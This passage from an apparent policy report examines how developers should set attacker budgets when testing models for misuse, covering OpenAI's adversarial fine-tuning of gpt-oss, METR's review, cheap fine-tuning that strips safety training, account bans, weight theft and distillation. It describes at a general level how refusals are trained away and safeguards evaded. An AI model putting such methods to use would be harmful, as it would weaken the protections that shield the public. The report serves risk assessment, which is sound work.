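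"Seven figures" can mean anything from $1 million to almost $10 million. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $9.5 million at $4.50 an hour. An attacker at the top of the range could pay for that run, so only a lack of skill, data or money for failed experiments would stop them from building their own model. Wallace and colleagues rule out this possibility partly because their attacker lacks the computing power, which suggests they had a smaller sum in mind. The model card also leaves estimates of fine-tuning costs for later, so readers can't tell how much of the assumed budget the testers used.

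The testers mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking, and compared both with o3, a model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields.

#### Biology

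The biology version learned to use a web browser and trained on public and company datasets. After early experiments showed that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the testers had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. The results on OpenAI's four main tests were:

| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
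|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Above the approximate expert score of 20% | Lower | Too close to separate from three others |
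| TroubleshootingBench, problems in unpublished protocols | Below the strong-expert score of 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |

The one-point lead over o3 is fragile. OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the release version of gpt-oss instead of a nearly finished one, ranks o3 first on that test too. In four further tests by SecureBio, the adapted model performed about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

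OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss, before comparing it with other open-weight models, though a capable attacker could have adapted DeepSeek or Kimi K2 as well. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison underestimates the other models' worst-case abilities. The extra biological risk from gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

#### Hacking

The hacking version trained on 264 challenges, mostly written for school and university competitions, and the testers kept the professional ones for the final test. They ran each challenge 16 times and estimated how often at least one of 12 tries would succeed. This measure is generous, because a challenge that the model solves in one run out of 16 counts as 75% solved.

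Fine-tuning raised the score on professional challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The adapted model scored three points below o3. Testers also had models attempt a whole operation in each of five simulated computer networks. No model completed any of them without hints.

The extra training helped less with hacking because it did not address what limited the model. In biology, most of the gain came from ending refusals and adding the browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, and the browser was of little use because the model did not try it 74% of the time and found helpful information with it only 4% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Training on more hacking challenges was unlikely to fix these, and OpenAI had trained the model extensively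 for long tasks before the study.

Other methods added little. For hacking, the testers trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and they had it propose several next steps and pick the best. None of the extra methods gained more than four percentage points. In biology, they asked the model the same question many times and took its most common answer, which did not improve the results.

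#### The estimate of 367 attempts

Wallace and colleagues also asked how far retries alone could take the model. They fitted this curve to its results, where k is the number of attempts:

Success rate = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the estimated chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 367 attempts count as only about 19 independent ones, because the model keeps failing in the same ways. The curve reached 75% on professional challenges at 367 attempts.

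The figure of 367 attempts is rough, and it is better evidence that the model needed a great many attempts than of the exact number. Wallace and colleagues call the method naive, and the standard test had only 16 runs per challenge, so the curve may extend far beyond the data. They also say in a caption that reaching 50%, which they treat as the level of a human professional, would already take hundreds of attempts.

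They think that 367 attempts may be feasible for well-resourced attackers working out of sight, for example by searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. They may overstate the resources an attacker needs to work out of sight. Even at $10 per attempt, 367 attempts would cost less than $4,000, which is within the budget of one professional on RAND's scale. Their point about live systems is sound. If each attempt had just a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, an attacker would have only a 2.5% chance of making all 367 unnoticed.

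### Was this a worst-case attacker?

The paper's title refers to worst-case risks, but its description of the attacker begins "We simulate a realistic adversary". Both labels can be accurate only if the study covers the worst attacker within some realistic range. Attackers in RAND's top tier have up to $1 billion and could train their own model, so the study doesn't cover every attacker that exists.

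The testers also differed from the attacker described. OpenAI used its own training software, internal datasets and o3, and few outsiders with a few million dollars would have had equally good resources. But a criminal group might have examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which the testers' training data lacked. The testers were probably better at training models than the described attacker and less knowledgeable about real attacks. A list of settings would show these differences, which are not apparent from labels like "worst-case" or "realistic".

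The study also didn't test the model with novices, although OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to them. Using experts to adapt the model makes sense if novices then use the result, but in the tests the model answered alone, and the testers compared its scores with those of experts. A model that is worse than experts at correcting protocols probably can't guide a beginner through an entire project, but the study can't show how high a score would indicate that a model could.

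Wallace and colleagues also note that their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and more training on documents that OpenAI had filtered out might have increased the model's biological knowledge. The margins of error were sometimes several points wide. In 2025 they concluded that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they instead write that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This claim is about the harm gpt-oss adds beyond existing models, so it could be true even if all of these models were dangerous.

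### What METR's review found

OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to examine its methods before the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and reports that OpenAI adopted nine. METR's table lists only eight as implemented, and the ninth is probably the one described as partly addressed. The model card's totals are higher, with 22 recommendations and 11 acted on, because they include the other reviewers' recommendations.

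One urgent request was to clarify how much computing power, expertise and data attackers with few resources were assumed to have. METR considers the paper's description of its attacker a sufficient answer, but that attacker has a seven-figure budget and is skilled at training models. The description does not explain what a person with $1,000 could do, so a reader concerned about poorer attackers learns only that the maximum threat from them should be no higher than the one in the study.

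OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the one in the paper. METR's example is a biology start-up that thoroughly retrains gpt-oss for its own research and publishes the weights. The start-up has no harmful intent, but an attacker could download the improved model for free. The assumed budget therefore leaves out one of the cheapest ways for an attacker to benefit from expensive training.

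METR also asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, registered in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the effect of a larger budget. According to METR, o3 was already close to the threshold and had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. We cannot tell whether the decision would have changed if ten times the money had raised gpt-oss's ProtocolQA score by five points.

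### Small budgets can bring large gains

Other researchers have worked with far less money. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured how much fine-tuning a model can resist if its developer removes texts related to biological threats from the original training data. They counted the attacker's effort in steps, each of which is one update of the weights, and in tokens, the words or parts of words that the model trains on. At about $4.50 per chip-hour, the stated budgets compare as follows:

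| Source | Budget | Approximate computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Eight H100-hours | Under $36 | More than 40% better than the baseline on easy hacking challenges |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, or 17 hours on two H200 chips | $150 | Models with filtered training data remained well below unfiltered ones |
| Magic's policy | Three months for one undergraduate | $1 million | None, since this is an assumption about the attacker |
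| Wallace and colleagues | Strong reinforcement learning and specialised data | Seven figures assumed | Biology scores near o3's, with little gain in hacking |

In the first and last rows, hacking performance improved more with $36 than with an assumed budget of millions, partly because the starting points differed. Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a smaller model that solved 58% of the challenges with one try and up to 20 rounds of interaction, so a 40% improvement is about 81%. Their best results for targets that the attacker could reset also included several tries, whereas OpenAI's baseline already allowed 12. Wei and colleagues' final test had only 36 challenges, which came from a competition for high school students.

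The $36 result still matters because none of the methods needed outside help or expert knowledge. The most effective one, which an amateur could use, was to have the model look at its failed attempt and write itself a better prompt before trying again. The first few dollars spent on a model probably bring the largest gains, and developers who have already spent them probably see less benefit from the next million. A tester who skips the cheap methods would underestimate even the weakest attacker.

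Wei and colleagues found that attackers gain much less from a small budget when the target can't be reset. In that case, an attacker has to improve the model before the attack by building a set of practice tasks and testing many versions. A small budget allows little of this work, so the $36 figure should not be applied to a live system.

#### A defence measured in steps

A defence that withstands 10,000 steps is strong compared with earlier ones, which attackers could consistently undo within several hundred steps or fewer, according to O'Brien and colleagues. But those 10,000 steps cost about $150, which an amateur could easily afford. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The same training on a similar model ten times as large would cost perhaps $1,500. The experiment shows that filtering withstands a cheap attack that used to work, but not whether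 it would withstand one costing $100,000.

The step count also covers only one way of spending the attacker's budget. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Another defence could block this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. An attacker who had not succeeded by step 10,000 would have little reason to continue to step 20,000 when a search tool would work better.

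O'Brien (2026) worries that the 2025 paper gave "a too rosy picture of data filtering". The paper argued that giving a model documents would help an attacker little, since a person could use the same search tool directly. O'Brien attributes this mistake to thinking of models as chatbots. By the fall of 2026, AI agents were helping O'Brien a great deal with programming that O'Brien already knew how to do. Tools that seem unimportant when a test is designed can be essential a year later.

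#### Attacks that the budget leaves out

Researchers who design defences often set the attacker's budget by excluding expensive attacks. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) protects a small part of an otherwise open model and assumes that the attacker trains only the rest. It leaves out attempts to remove, replace or retrain the protected part because these would cost substantially more than ordinary fine-tuning. Excluding them is reasonable for an attacker with $1,000, but someone with $1 million might pay the extra cost, so the defence needs a separate test before anyone relies on it against such an attacker.

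*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences to four open-weight models and continued the same harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at its release. Most of the defences only delayed the attacker, and someone who ended the test early would have mistaken the delay for protection. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability.

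### When does a larger budget stop mattering?

If a model's score stays the same as spending rises from $10,000 to $10 million, a criminal group and a state can get about the same performance from it. They may still do different amounts of harm, because one has better operators or more targets, but the developer no longer needs to worry about exactly how much to spend on testing. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and rounds of interaction until results level off, and publishing evidence that they have levelled off.

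Zloczower and colleagues take a simple check from earlier security research: doubling the attacker's effort should not increase the success rate. According to the same research, few realistic attackers could run 100 rounds of an attack but not 1,000, so an evaluator who stops at 100 has probably chosen that limit for convenience.

A tester who doubles the budget only once can easily miss a slow rise in the model's score. Suppose a model solves half of 100 challenges, and each doubling of the budget adds four percentage points. Chance alone would typically move the difference between two independent tests by about seven points, so the tester would probably see nothing unusual. But going from $10,000 to $1 million takes between six and seven doublings, which would add about 27 points. To rule out a slow rise, the tester needs many more challenges or a comparison across a much wider range of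 budgets. Even then, the tester could miss a sudden rise beyond the largest budget tested, like the earlier example of a model that went from 10% to 45% between $100,000 and $5 million.

A flat line at zero is especially hard to interpret. OpenAI ran each scenario in its simulated networks 30 times. If a model had a 2% chance of succeeding in one scenario, 30 independent runs would all fail more than half the time, but an attacker who could make 367 independent attempts on a copy of that network would almost certainly succeed. The zeros show that gpt-oss and o3 were unreliable at these operations in August 2025, not what a patient attacker could have achieved.

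Scores can also level off at the top because a test is too easy. OpenAI stopped reporting results on high school challenges for this reason. More money can't raise a score above 100%, but it might still help with harder tasks.

#### Has the model reached its limit, or has the tester?

The results for gpt-oss could mean that further adaptation would have improved the model little. Wallace and colleagues tried several methods, and the failures they saw were ones that narrow training would not easily fix. They also halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's original training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. This suggests that an attacker would not gain much just by restoring the data.

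But the same study gives reasons to think the testers ran out of methods or data. They had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they did not try dividing a task among several copies of the model, although earlier research had found that this helps. They also say that further training on the filtered documents might bring gains, despite the comparison with o4-mini. The flat results are therefore fairly good evidence about the methods they tried, but much weaker evidence about what a different team could do with the same money.

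Changing the method is therefore more informative than repeating it. Wei and colleagues found that the benefit of plain retries shrank as the number of tries grew, but that revising the prompt after each failure did better with the same number of tries. Someone who looked only at the plain retries would have thought the model was closer to its limit than it was, so a plateau with one method is not enough to establish the maximum achievable threat.

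Testers can check for a shortage of data in a similar way. They could fine-tune the model on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it. If the score is still rising when they use all of it, more data would probably help, and an attacker who can obtain more is worth testing separately. If the score stops rising at half, more of the same kind of data probably won't help, though a different kind might.

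Outside reviewers can suggest methods that the developer's own team missed. OpenAI added its set of faulty protocols after METR recommended training data closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI rejected another reviewer's suggestion to have the model choose the best of several answers in every test, partly because it expected only limited gains. This was plausible, given the small gains in hacking, but OpenAI would have had to run the tests to find out.

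Even a curve that is flat today may rise later. The Frontier Model Forum warns that abilities out of reach at a model's launch may become accessible within months through better prompts or tools, and suggests adding a safety margin or treating results as valid for a limited time. The studies by Wei, O'Brien, Zloczower and their colleagues all used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so their curves can't show where the leading models level off. The curves for gpt-oss may also rise, even though its weights haven't changed, because OpenAI tried to teach it hacking with solutions from a precursor of o3, and an attacker in late 2026 could use solutions from a much better model.

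## How do open weights and API access change what an attacker can do?

An adaptation budget is only useful to an attacker who has access to the model. In the formula for maximum threat, X(a) is the set of adaptations attacker a can carry out, and a developer can shrink this set by keeping the weights on its own servers. A group that has 220,000 chip-hours for training has little use for them if it can only send the model questions.

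### Four levels of access

Zhang places access on a spectrum, from models that a company uses only internally to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. Four points along it give attackers quite different opportunities:

| Access | Possible adaptation | What the developer can see and stop | Attackers to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | Prompts, tools, agent software, repeated attempts | Sees the requests; can block them, limit their number or close the account | Anyone who can open or steal an account |
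| Fine-tuning service | All of that, plus training on the attacker's own data | Also sees the training data and can test the retrained model | People who know the harmful field but could not train a model themselves |
| Vetted access for trusted users | Much the same as through the API, but with some filters switched off | Knows who the users are and can withdraw approval | Dishonest insiders at approved organisations, and anyone who takes over an approved account |
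| Downloaded weights | Any training or tools, and as many attempts as the hardware allows | Nothing after the download | Everyone, including future attackers with better methods |

Developers of closed models can also update their filters after release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists identity checks for users and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses.

These controls work less well when an attacker can easily start again. Suppose a harmful project takes 200 requests, and each request has a 1% chance of leading the developer to close the account. An attacker with a single account would finish only 13% of the time, but one who can open a new account and carry on would always finish, losing two accounts on average. Closing accounts is therefore much more effective if opening a new one requires proof of identity rather than only an email address. Even identity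 checks don't stop someone who uses other people's accounts, as the French-speaking activist did for a month with stolen API keys.

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without downloading them. The customer uploads training data, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the result through the API. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's learned refusals, but separate filters on the developer's servers can still check every question and answer. The developer can also inspect the training data, although harmful intent is hard to recognise in a field like biology, where the same data often has peaceful uses.

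A fine-tuning service also lowers the skill an attacker needs, because the developer does most of the technical work. The radicalised microbiologist in Zhang's example, who knows a lot about biology and little about AI, could probably use such a service but might struggle to retrain a downloaded model.

Vetted access exists because some legitimate users need answers that filters would block. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows exemptions from the company's filters for trusted users. A developer can also reserve a whole model for approved users. Zhang gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic did not release publicly because of cybersecurity concerns.

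Vetting greatly reduces the number of possible attackers. If one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, as in the earlier example, 10,000 approved users would include 0.01 such people on average. The true figure is probably higher, because someone with that intent has a strong reason to apply. Approved users also tend to be experts, so a test of what they could do with the less filtered model should use skilled people, not novices.

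None of the developer's controls remain once an attacker has downloaded a model's weights. In October 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that researchers had found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, according to the news summary *Media Monitor* (2026).

Some releases fall between these levels. For example, RAND considers models that a customer runs on its own premises. The public can't download such a model, but a thief can steal it from either the customer or the developer, so the weights are only as safe as the less secure of the two.

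An attacker who meets strong filters on one company's API may switch to a downloadable model that is almost as good. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as evidence of the limits of safeguards that developers control.

### Why an open release reaches more attackers over time

A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a closed model after its release can add a filter or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer can only stop offering the weights, and people who already have them can keep using and sharing them.

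A model's size makes some difference to how easily an attacker using it can be stopped. The NTIA, a US government agency that has studied open-weight models, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. A data centre can remove a model that a customer is running, but nobody can send a takedown request to an unknown person running a small model on their own computer.

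Adaptation also gets cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance with a language model halved about every eight months. If the cost of a given adaptation fell at the same rate, it would follow this curve, where t is the number of months since release:

Cost(t) = cost at release × 2^(−t/8)

In the invented example from the start, a $5 million adaptation took the model past the 30% threshold, so at release only an OC4 operation could afford it. After 19 months, the adaptation would cost $1 million, which a crime syndicate in OC3 could pay. After about six years, it would cost $10,000, the limit for a single professional in OC2. A developer who assumed the attacker was a crime syndicate would have assessed the model correctly at release, but that assessment would have been wrong less than two years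 later.

The actual decline could be faster or slower. The eight-month figure covers improvements in methods for training models from scratch, not for adapting finished ones, and it excludes changes in chip prices. Specialists who write training examples won't become cheaper nearly that fast unless AI models can replace them.

A released model may add less to the danger over time, even as it becomes easier to misuse. Once someone releases a stronger open model, attackers can achieve more without the older one, which may then add nothing. The most important period is therefore between a model's release and the point when attackers have something better, which could be less than a year. But a developer can't rely on a better model replacing its own that soon, because the next open model may be weaker in the relevant field, or its developer may have removed dangerous material from its training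 data.

### The start-up that does the work for a novice

Attackers can benefit from retraining that someone else has already paid for, without waiting for prices to fall. In METR's example, a biology start-up retrains an open model for its own research and publishes the weights. Such a company can spend millions of dollars on retraining because it expects to earn the money back, and it may have laboratory data and specialists that no novice could obtain.

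The earlier formula with a separate user u can include this possibility. Let P be the set of versions that other people have published. A novice can then achieve:

T(M, novice) = max p(M, x, u = novice), over all x in X(novice) or P

A developer who tests only what novices could do alone leaves out what they could do with a version of the model that someone else has improved. Suppose the developer gives the released model to a group of novices and 2% succeed at a dangerous task. A year later, a start-up publishes its modified version, and 15% of similar novices succeed with it. The 2% figure was correct for the released model, but an attacker has no reason to keep using the weaker version.

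A better test would have experts adapt the model, with a budget that a legitimate company might have, and then have novices use the result. This costs more than doing either alone, and hardly anyone seems to have done both. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, experts adapted the model but no novices used it. In the Active Site trial, novices used models that nobody had adapted specially for biology.

The chance that at least one start-up publishes such a model rises with the number of groups that try, though possibly none ever will. If 20 groups have the money and data to retrain a popular model for biology, and each has a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous version, the chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). This figure assumes that the groups decide independently, and it is too high if most of them follow the same norms. But a small company that retrains someone else's model is unlikely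 to have a frontier safety policy, and may never test its version for dangerous abilities.

The novice still has to find the right version, run it and apply its advice. A published model can't supply a laboratory or practical skill, so reusing one narrows the gap between novices and experts much more in hacking than in biology. In both fields, though, testers should base the adaptation budget on what the richest group likely to publish its work could spend, even if the people who use that work have much less money.

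### When a state steals the weights

A closed model's weights can be stolen, which would give the thief the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model. Running a model is also cheap compared with training one. RAND's 2024 report puts the cost of training GPT-4 at a reported $78 million, and the cost of running a model of that kind at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief who spent $1,000 on computing could generate 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words.

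Leaks of leading models have already happened. The report points to at least one clear example and a possible second, citing news stories about models from Meta and Mistral. To help developers decide how much protection they need, it defines five security levels (SL), one for each tier of attacker:

| Level | What the system can likely stop | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
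| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, even for authorised staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

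The higher levels are less certain. For SL5, RAND requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system stops most attacks, and in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 protections would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

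Developers don't normally publish their security level. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading AI companies are between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is right, most of these companies could not count on stopping even a standard state operation, and a tester who assumes a state attacker should also assume that the attacker has the weights.

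#### Do the people who gain most also steal?

Google DeepMind doesn't think every dangerous model needs protection against theft by states. For CBRN weapons, it argues that the attackers who would gain most from a model are unlikely to be good at stealing weights. It accepts that a state might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft. It thinks stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation.

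For both kinds of model, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Earlier versions of the framework recommended plain SL2, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company reserves SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI development and SL4 for those that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers. It may accept weaker security if other public models have similar abilities and less protection.

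The biological argument depends on the thief and the user being the same person. A skilled group could steal a model and publish it, which would give an attacker with few resources full access without stealing anything. A state has a strong reason to keep a stolen model to itself, since publishing it would also help rivals. Criminals have less reason to keep it secret and might threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays. Google DeepMind's extra protections against well-resourced non-state attackers partly address this, but they also show that a developer can't decide how well to protect weights only by considering whether a novice could steal them.

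AI may also make weights easier to steal. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that security researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help. Breaking into a company is only a first step towards stealing its weights, so this doesn't show that three people could steal a leading model. But it makes it riskier to use attackers' size and budget to infer what they can steal, as Google DeepMind's argument does.

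#### Anthropic's higher recommendation

Anthropic recommends stronger security for its higher biological threshold, which concerns a well-resourced team using a model in place of a world-leading specialist. It wants every leading developer to make a strong case that such a team could not cause catastrophic harm by using the product or stealing the weights. Making that case would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For the lower threshold, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, it recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft.

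The two companies reach different conclusions largely because they assume different attackers. Google DeepMind's biological threshold concerns people with low to medium resources, who would struggle to steal a model. Anthropic's higher threshold includes teams that might have a state's help, so Anthropic has to treat theft as a realistic way for them to get the model. Each company has to decide whose misuse it is worried about before it can tell how much security it needs.

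Anthropic adds that the level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible system of safety rules. If two states both enforced such rules on their AI developers, the developers in each country would not need to treat the other state as a threat to their weights. This could save a lot of money, but only if each state could verify that the other was following the rules.

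For a higher threshold, about automated research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even teams backed by top-tier states couldn't use a theft to cause a catastrophe. It again suggests roughly SL4. By RAND's definitions, that level stops most of a leading state's standard operations but not those it prioritises most, and a model that could automate AI research would probably be a top priority. SL4 therefore seems too low for the attacker Anthropic describes. The company plans ambitious research into protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests it recognises the gap.

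### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, gives an attacker an alternative to stealing a closed model's weights. The attacker sends the closed model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. The attacker has the second model's weights, so they can change it freely and the original model's developer can't withdraw it.

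This mainly suits well-resourced groups, because it takes a good starting model, the skill to train it and the money for many queries. If each answer cost one cent, ten million answers would cost $100,000, which the crime syndicates on RAND's scale could afford. As with the start-up, a novice could benefit if the group published its copy.

Filters only partly protect against distillation. If a model refuses dangerous questions about biology, a copy can't learn those answers from it. But the copy can still learn general skills such as programming and planning, and the attacker can add specialised data afterwards. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model, and its SL3 protections include a limit on queries from one set of credentials, which an attacker with many accounts may be able to get around. The experts in RAND's study agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI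 was highly uncertain in 2024.

A developer can test for this by training an open model on as many of its own model's answers as its usage limits would allow a determined customer to collect. Testers would then adapt the copy and measure its dangerous abilities. A result above the threshold would mean that keeping the weights private gives less protection than it seems to, even if nobody steals them.

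### Which tests each kind of release needs

For a model available only through an API, testers should try to get past the safeguards with the prompts, tools and number of requests that an attacker could use before the developer intervened. They should assume attackers include anyone who can get an account and, for hacking, groups that build their own agent software. If the developer offers fine-tuning, testers need to try that too, using data from experts in the harmful field and keeping the service's real checks in place. If vetted users get a version with fewer filters, testers should test that version and find out how easily an outsider could get an approved account.

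Safeguards matter much less for an open-weight release because an attacker can remove them. Testers should fine-tune the model on a budget that a well-funded company or criminal group could afford, give it the best available tools, and measure what both experts and novices can do with it. They should also leave a margin for cheaper and better future methods.

A closed model needs the same tests if the developer may publish the weights later, if customers hold copies that the developer can't fully protect, or if somebody who would gain from the model is capable of stealing it. In the first case, waiting to test until just before release leaves little time to change anything. The third case includes a developer who takes state attackers seriously but has only SL3 security.

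How much a possible theft matters depends on its probability. Let s be the chance that the attacker gets the weights while the model is still useful. The attacker's average chance of success is then:

(1 − s) × T(through the API) + s × T(with the weights)

Suppose a state would succeed at a dangerous task 20% of the time through the API and 60% with the weights. Its average success rate reaches a 30% threshold when s, the probability that it has the weights, is 25%. A developer concerned with the maximum rather than the average would count the full 60% as soon as theft is plausible. Estimates of s are likely to be poor, partly because many intrusions by skilled attackers stay hidden for years, as RAND notes. The lack of a known theft is therefore weak evidence that nobody has the weights.

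Developers can sometimes avoid estimating s by first testing the model as if its weights were public. If the model stays well below the threshold after serious fine-tuning, neither theft nor a failure of the filters would matter much for that risk. The developer needs to know how well its filters and security work only if the model crosses the threshold. This approach is safe only if the tests are demanding, and Google DeepMind warns that other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do.

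## Should a safety decision assume the worst case or a realistic attacker?

A test can give a different result for each attacker, but the developer has to make one decision about the model. In the invented example from the start of this report, the model stays below the 30% threshold for attackers with $1,000 or $100,000 but reaches 45% for one with $5 million. A developer who assumes the worst case would restrict the model because of the 45% result. One who assumes a realistic attacker would first ask whether anybody with $5 million is likely to try, and how well they would do without the model.

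### The case for assuming the worst

A developer who holds a model back by mistake can release it later, but nobody can recall dangerous weights once they are released. Releasing a dangerous model is therefore the more serious mistake, and a cautious developer will guard against it.

Testers are also more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it, because they can easily overlook a method that somebody else will find. Zhang cites work by the AI Security Institute in which models solved more hacking tasks when they were allowed to generate more text, so earlier tests with low limits had underestimated attackers. He also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

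A developer who prepares only for typical attackers is unprotected against an exceptional one, and for some harms a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A bank that loses money to a new kind of fraud can study the case and improve its defences before the next one, but after an engineered virus has spread around the world, there may be no chance to do the same.

Security engineers have traditionally assumed a capable opponent for similar reasons. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) describes the traditional approach as requiring a system to withstand every possible attack. He criticises it as a guide to everyday cybercrime but considers it appropriate for systems that need very high assurance. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon arguably belongs in that category.

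### How long does a $5 million ability stay expensive?

The earlier calculation for open weights had costs halving every eight months, which is almost a threefold fall each year. They may fall faster than that. If the cost of a given result falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is:

Cost(t) = cost today / r^t

The $5 million result in the example would become cheaper at these rates:

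| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $1.7 million | $560,000 | $190,000 | 5.7 years |
| Fivefold | $1 million | $200,000 | $40,000 | 3.9 years |
| Tenfold | $500,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 2.7 years |

At the tenfold rate, work that takes a state-sized budget today would fall within the budget of one hacker on RAND's scale within three years. A $5 million test today would therefore measure what many people could soon do.

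The tenfold rate is at the upper end of two recent estimates. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of using AI at a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found the same range for leading models on science and mathematics tests between April 2024 and November 2025. On the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites other estimates of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score.

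These figures probably overstate how quickly the cost of misusing a particular released model falls. They track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is often a new one, whereas a released model's weights stay the same. Cheaper chips reduce the cost only about 1.3-fold each year. Better adaptation methods would reduce it further, but some costs, such as laboratory work, may hardly fall. Epoch AI also warns that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, and that the trend may slow.

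If a newer model makes the ability cheap, withholding the older one would not have prevented it. The calculation is then a reason to worry more about a whole series of releases than about any one of them. The delay may also help defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how the largest investors reach an ability first and have something better by the time smaller ones catch up. If those investors warn the people at risk and help them prepare, an attack that would have worked in the first year may fail in the third.

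The cost of running the most advanced models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, so new abilities tend to be expensive when they first appear. A tester who assumes that the attacker has little money is likely to miss a dangerous ability at that stage, when a warning would be most useful. This is a good reason to test with a large budget even if nobody rich is likely to attack.

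### The case for a realistic attacker

An attacker with unlimited resources doesn't need the model. Even the leading state in the earlier example, which succeeded 75% of the time with the model, would have succeeded 70% of the time without it. A developer who withheld the model because of the 75% figure would lower that state's success rate by only five percentage points.

Withholding an open-weight model would also have drawbacks. Companies and hospitals can run such a model on their own computers to look for security flaws, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. Some research on how models work requires access to the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists these benefits and others, such as adapting models to languages that large companies neglect. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation,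 and Z.ai, which develops open-weight models and so has an interest in releasing them. The benefits to defenders are still real, and strict limits would remove them even if nobody attacked.

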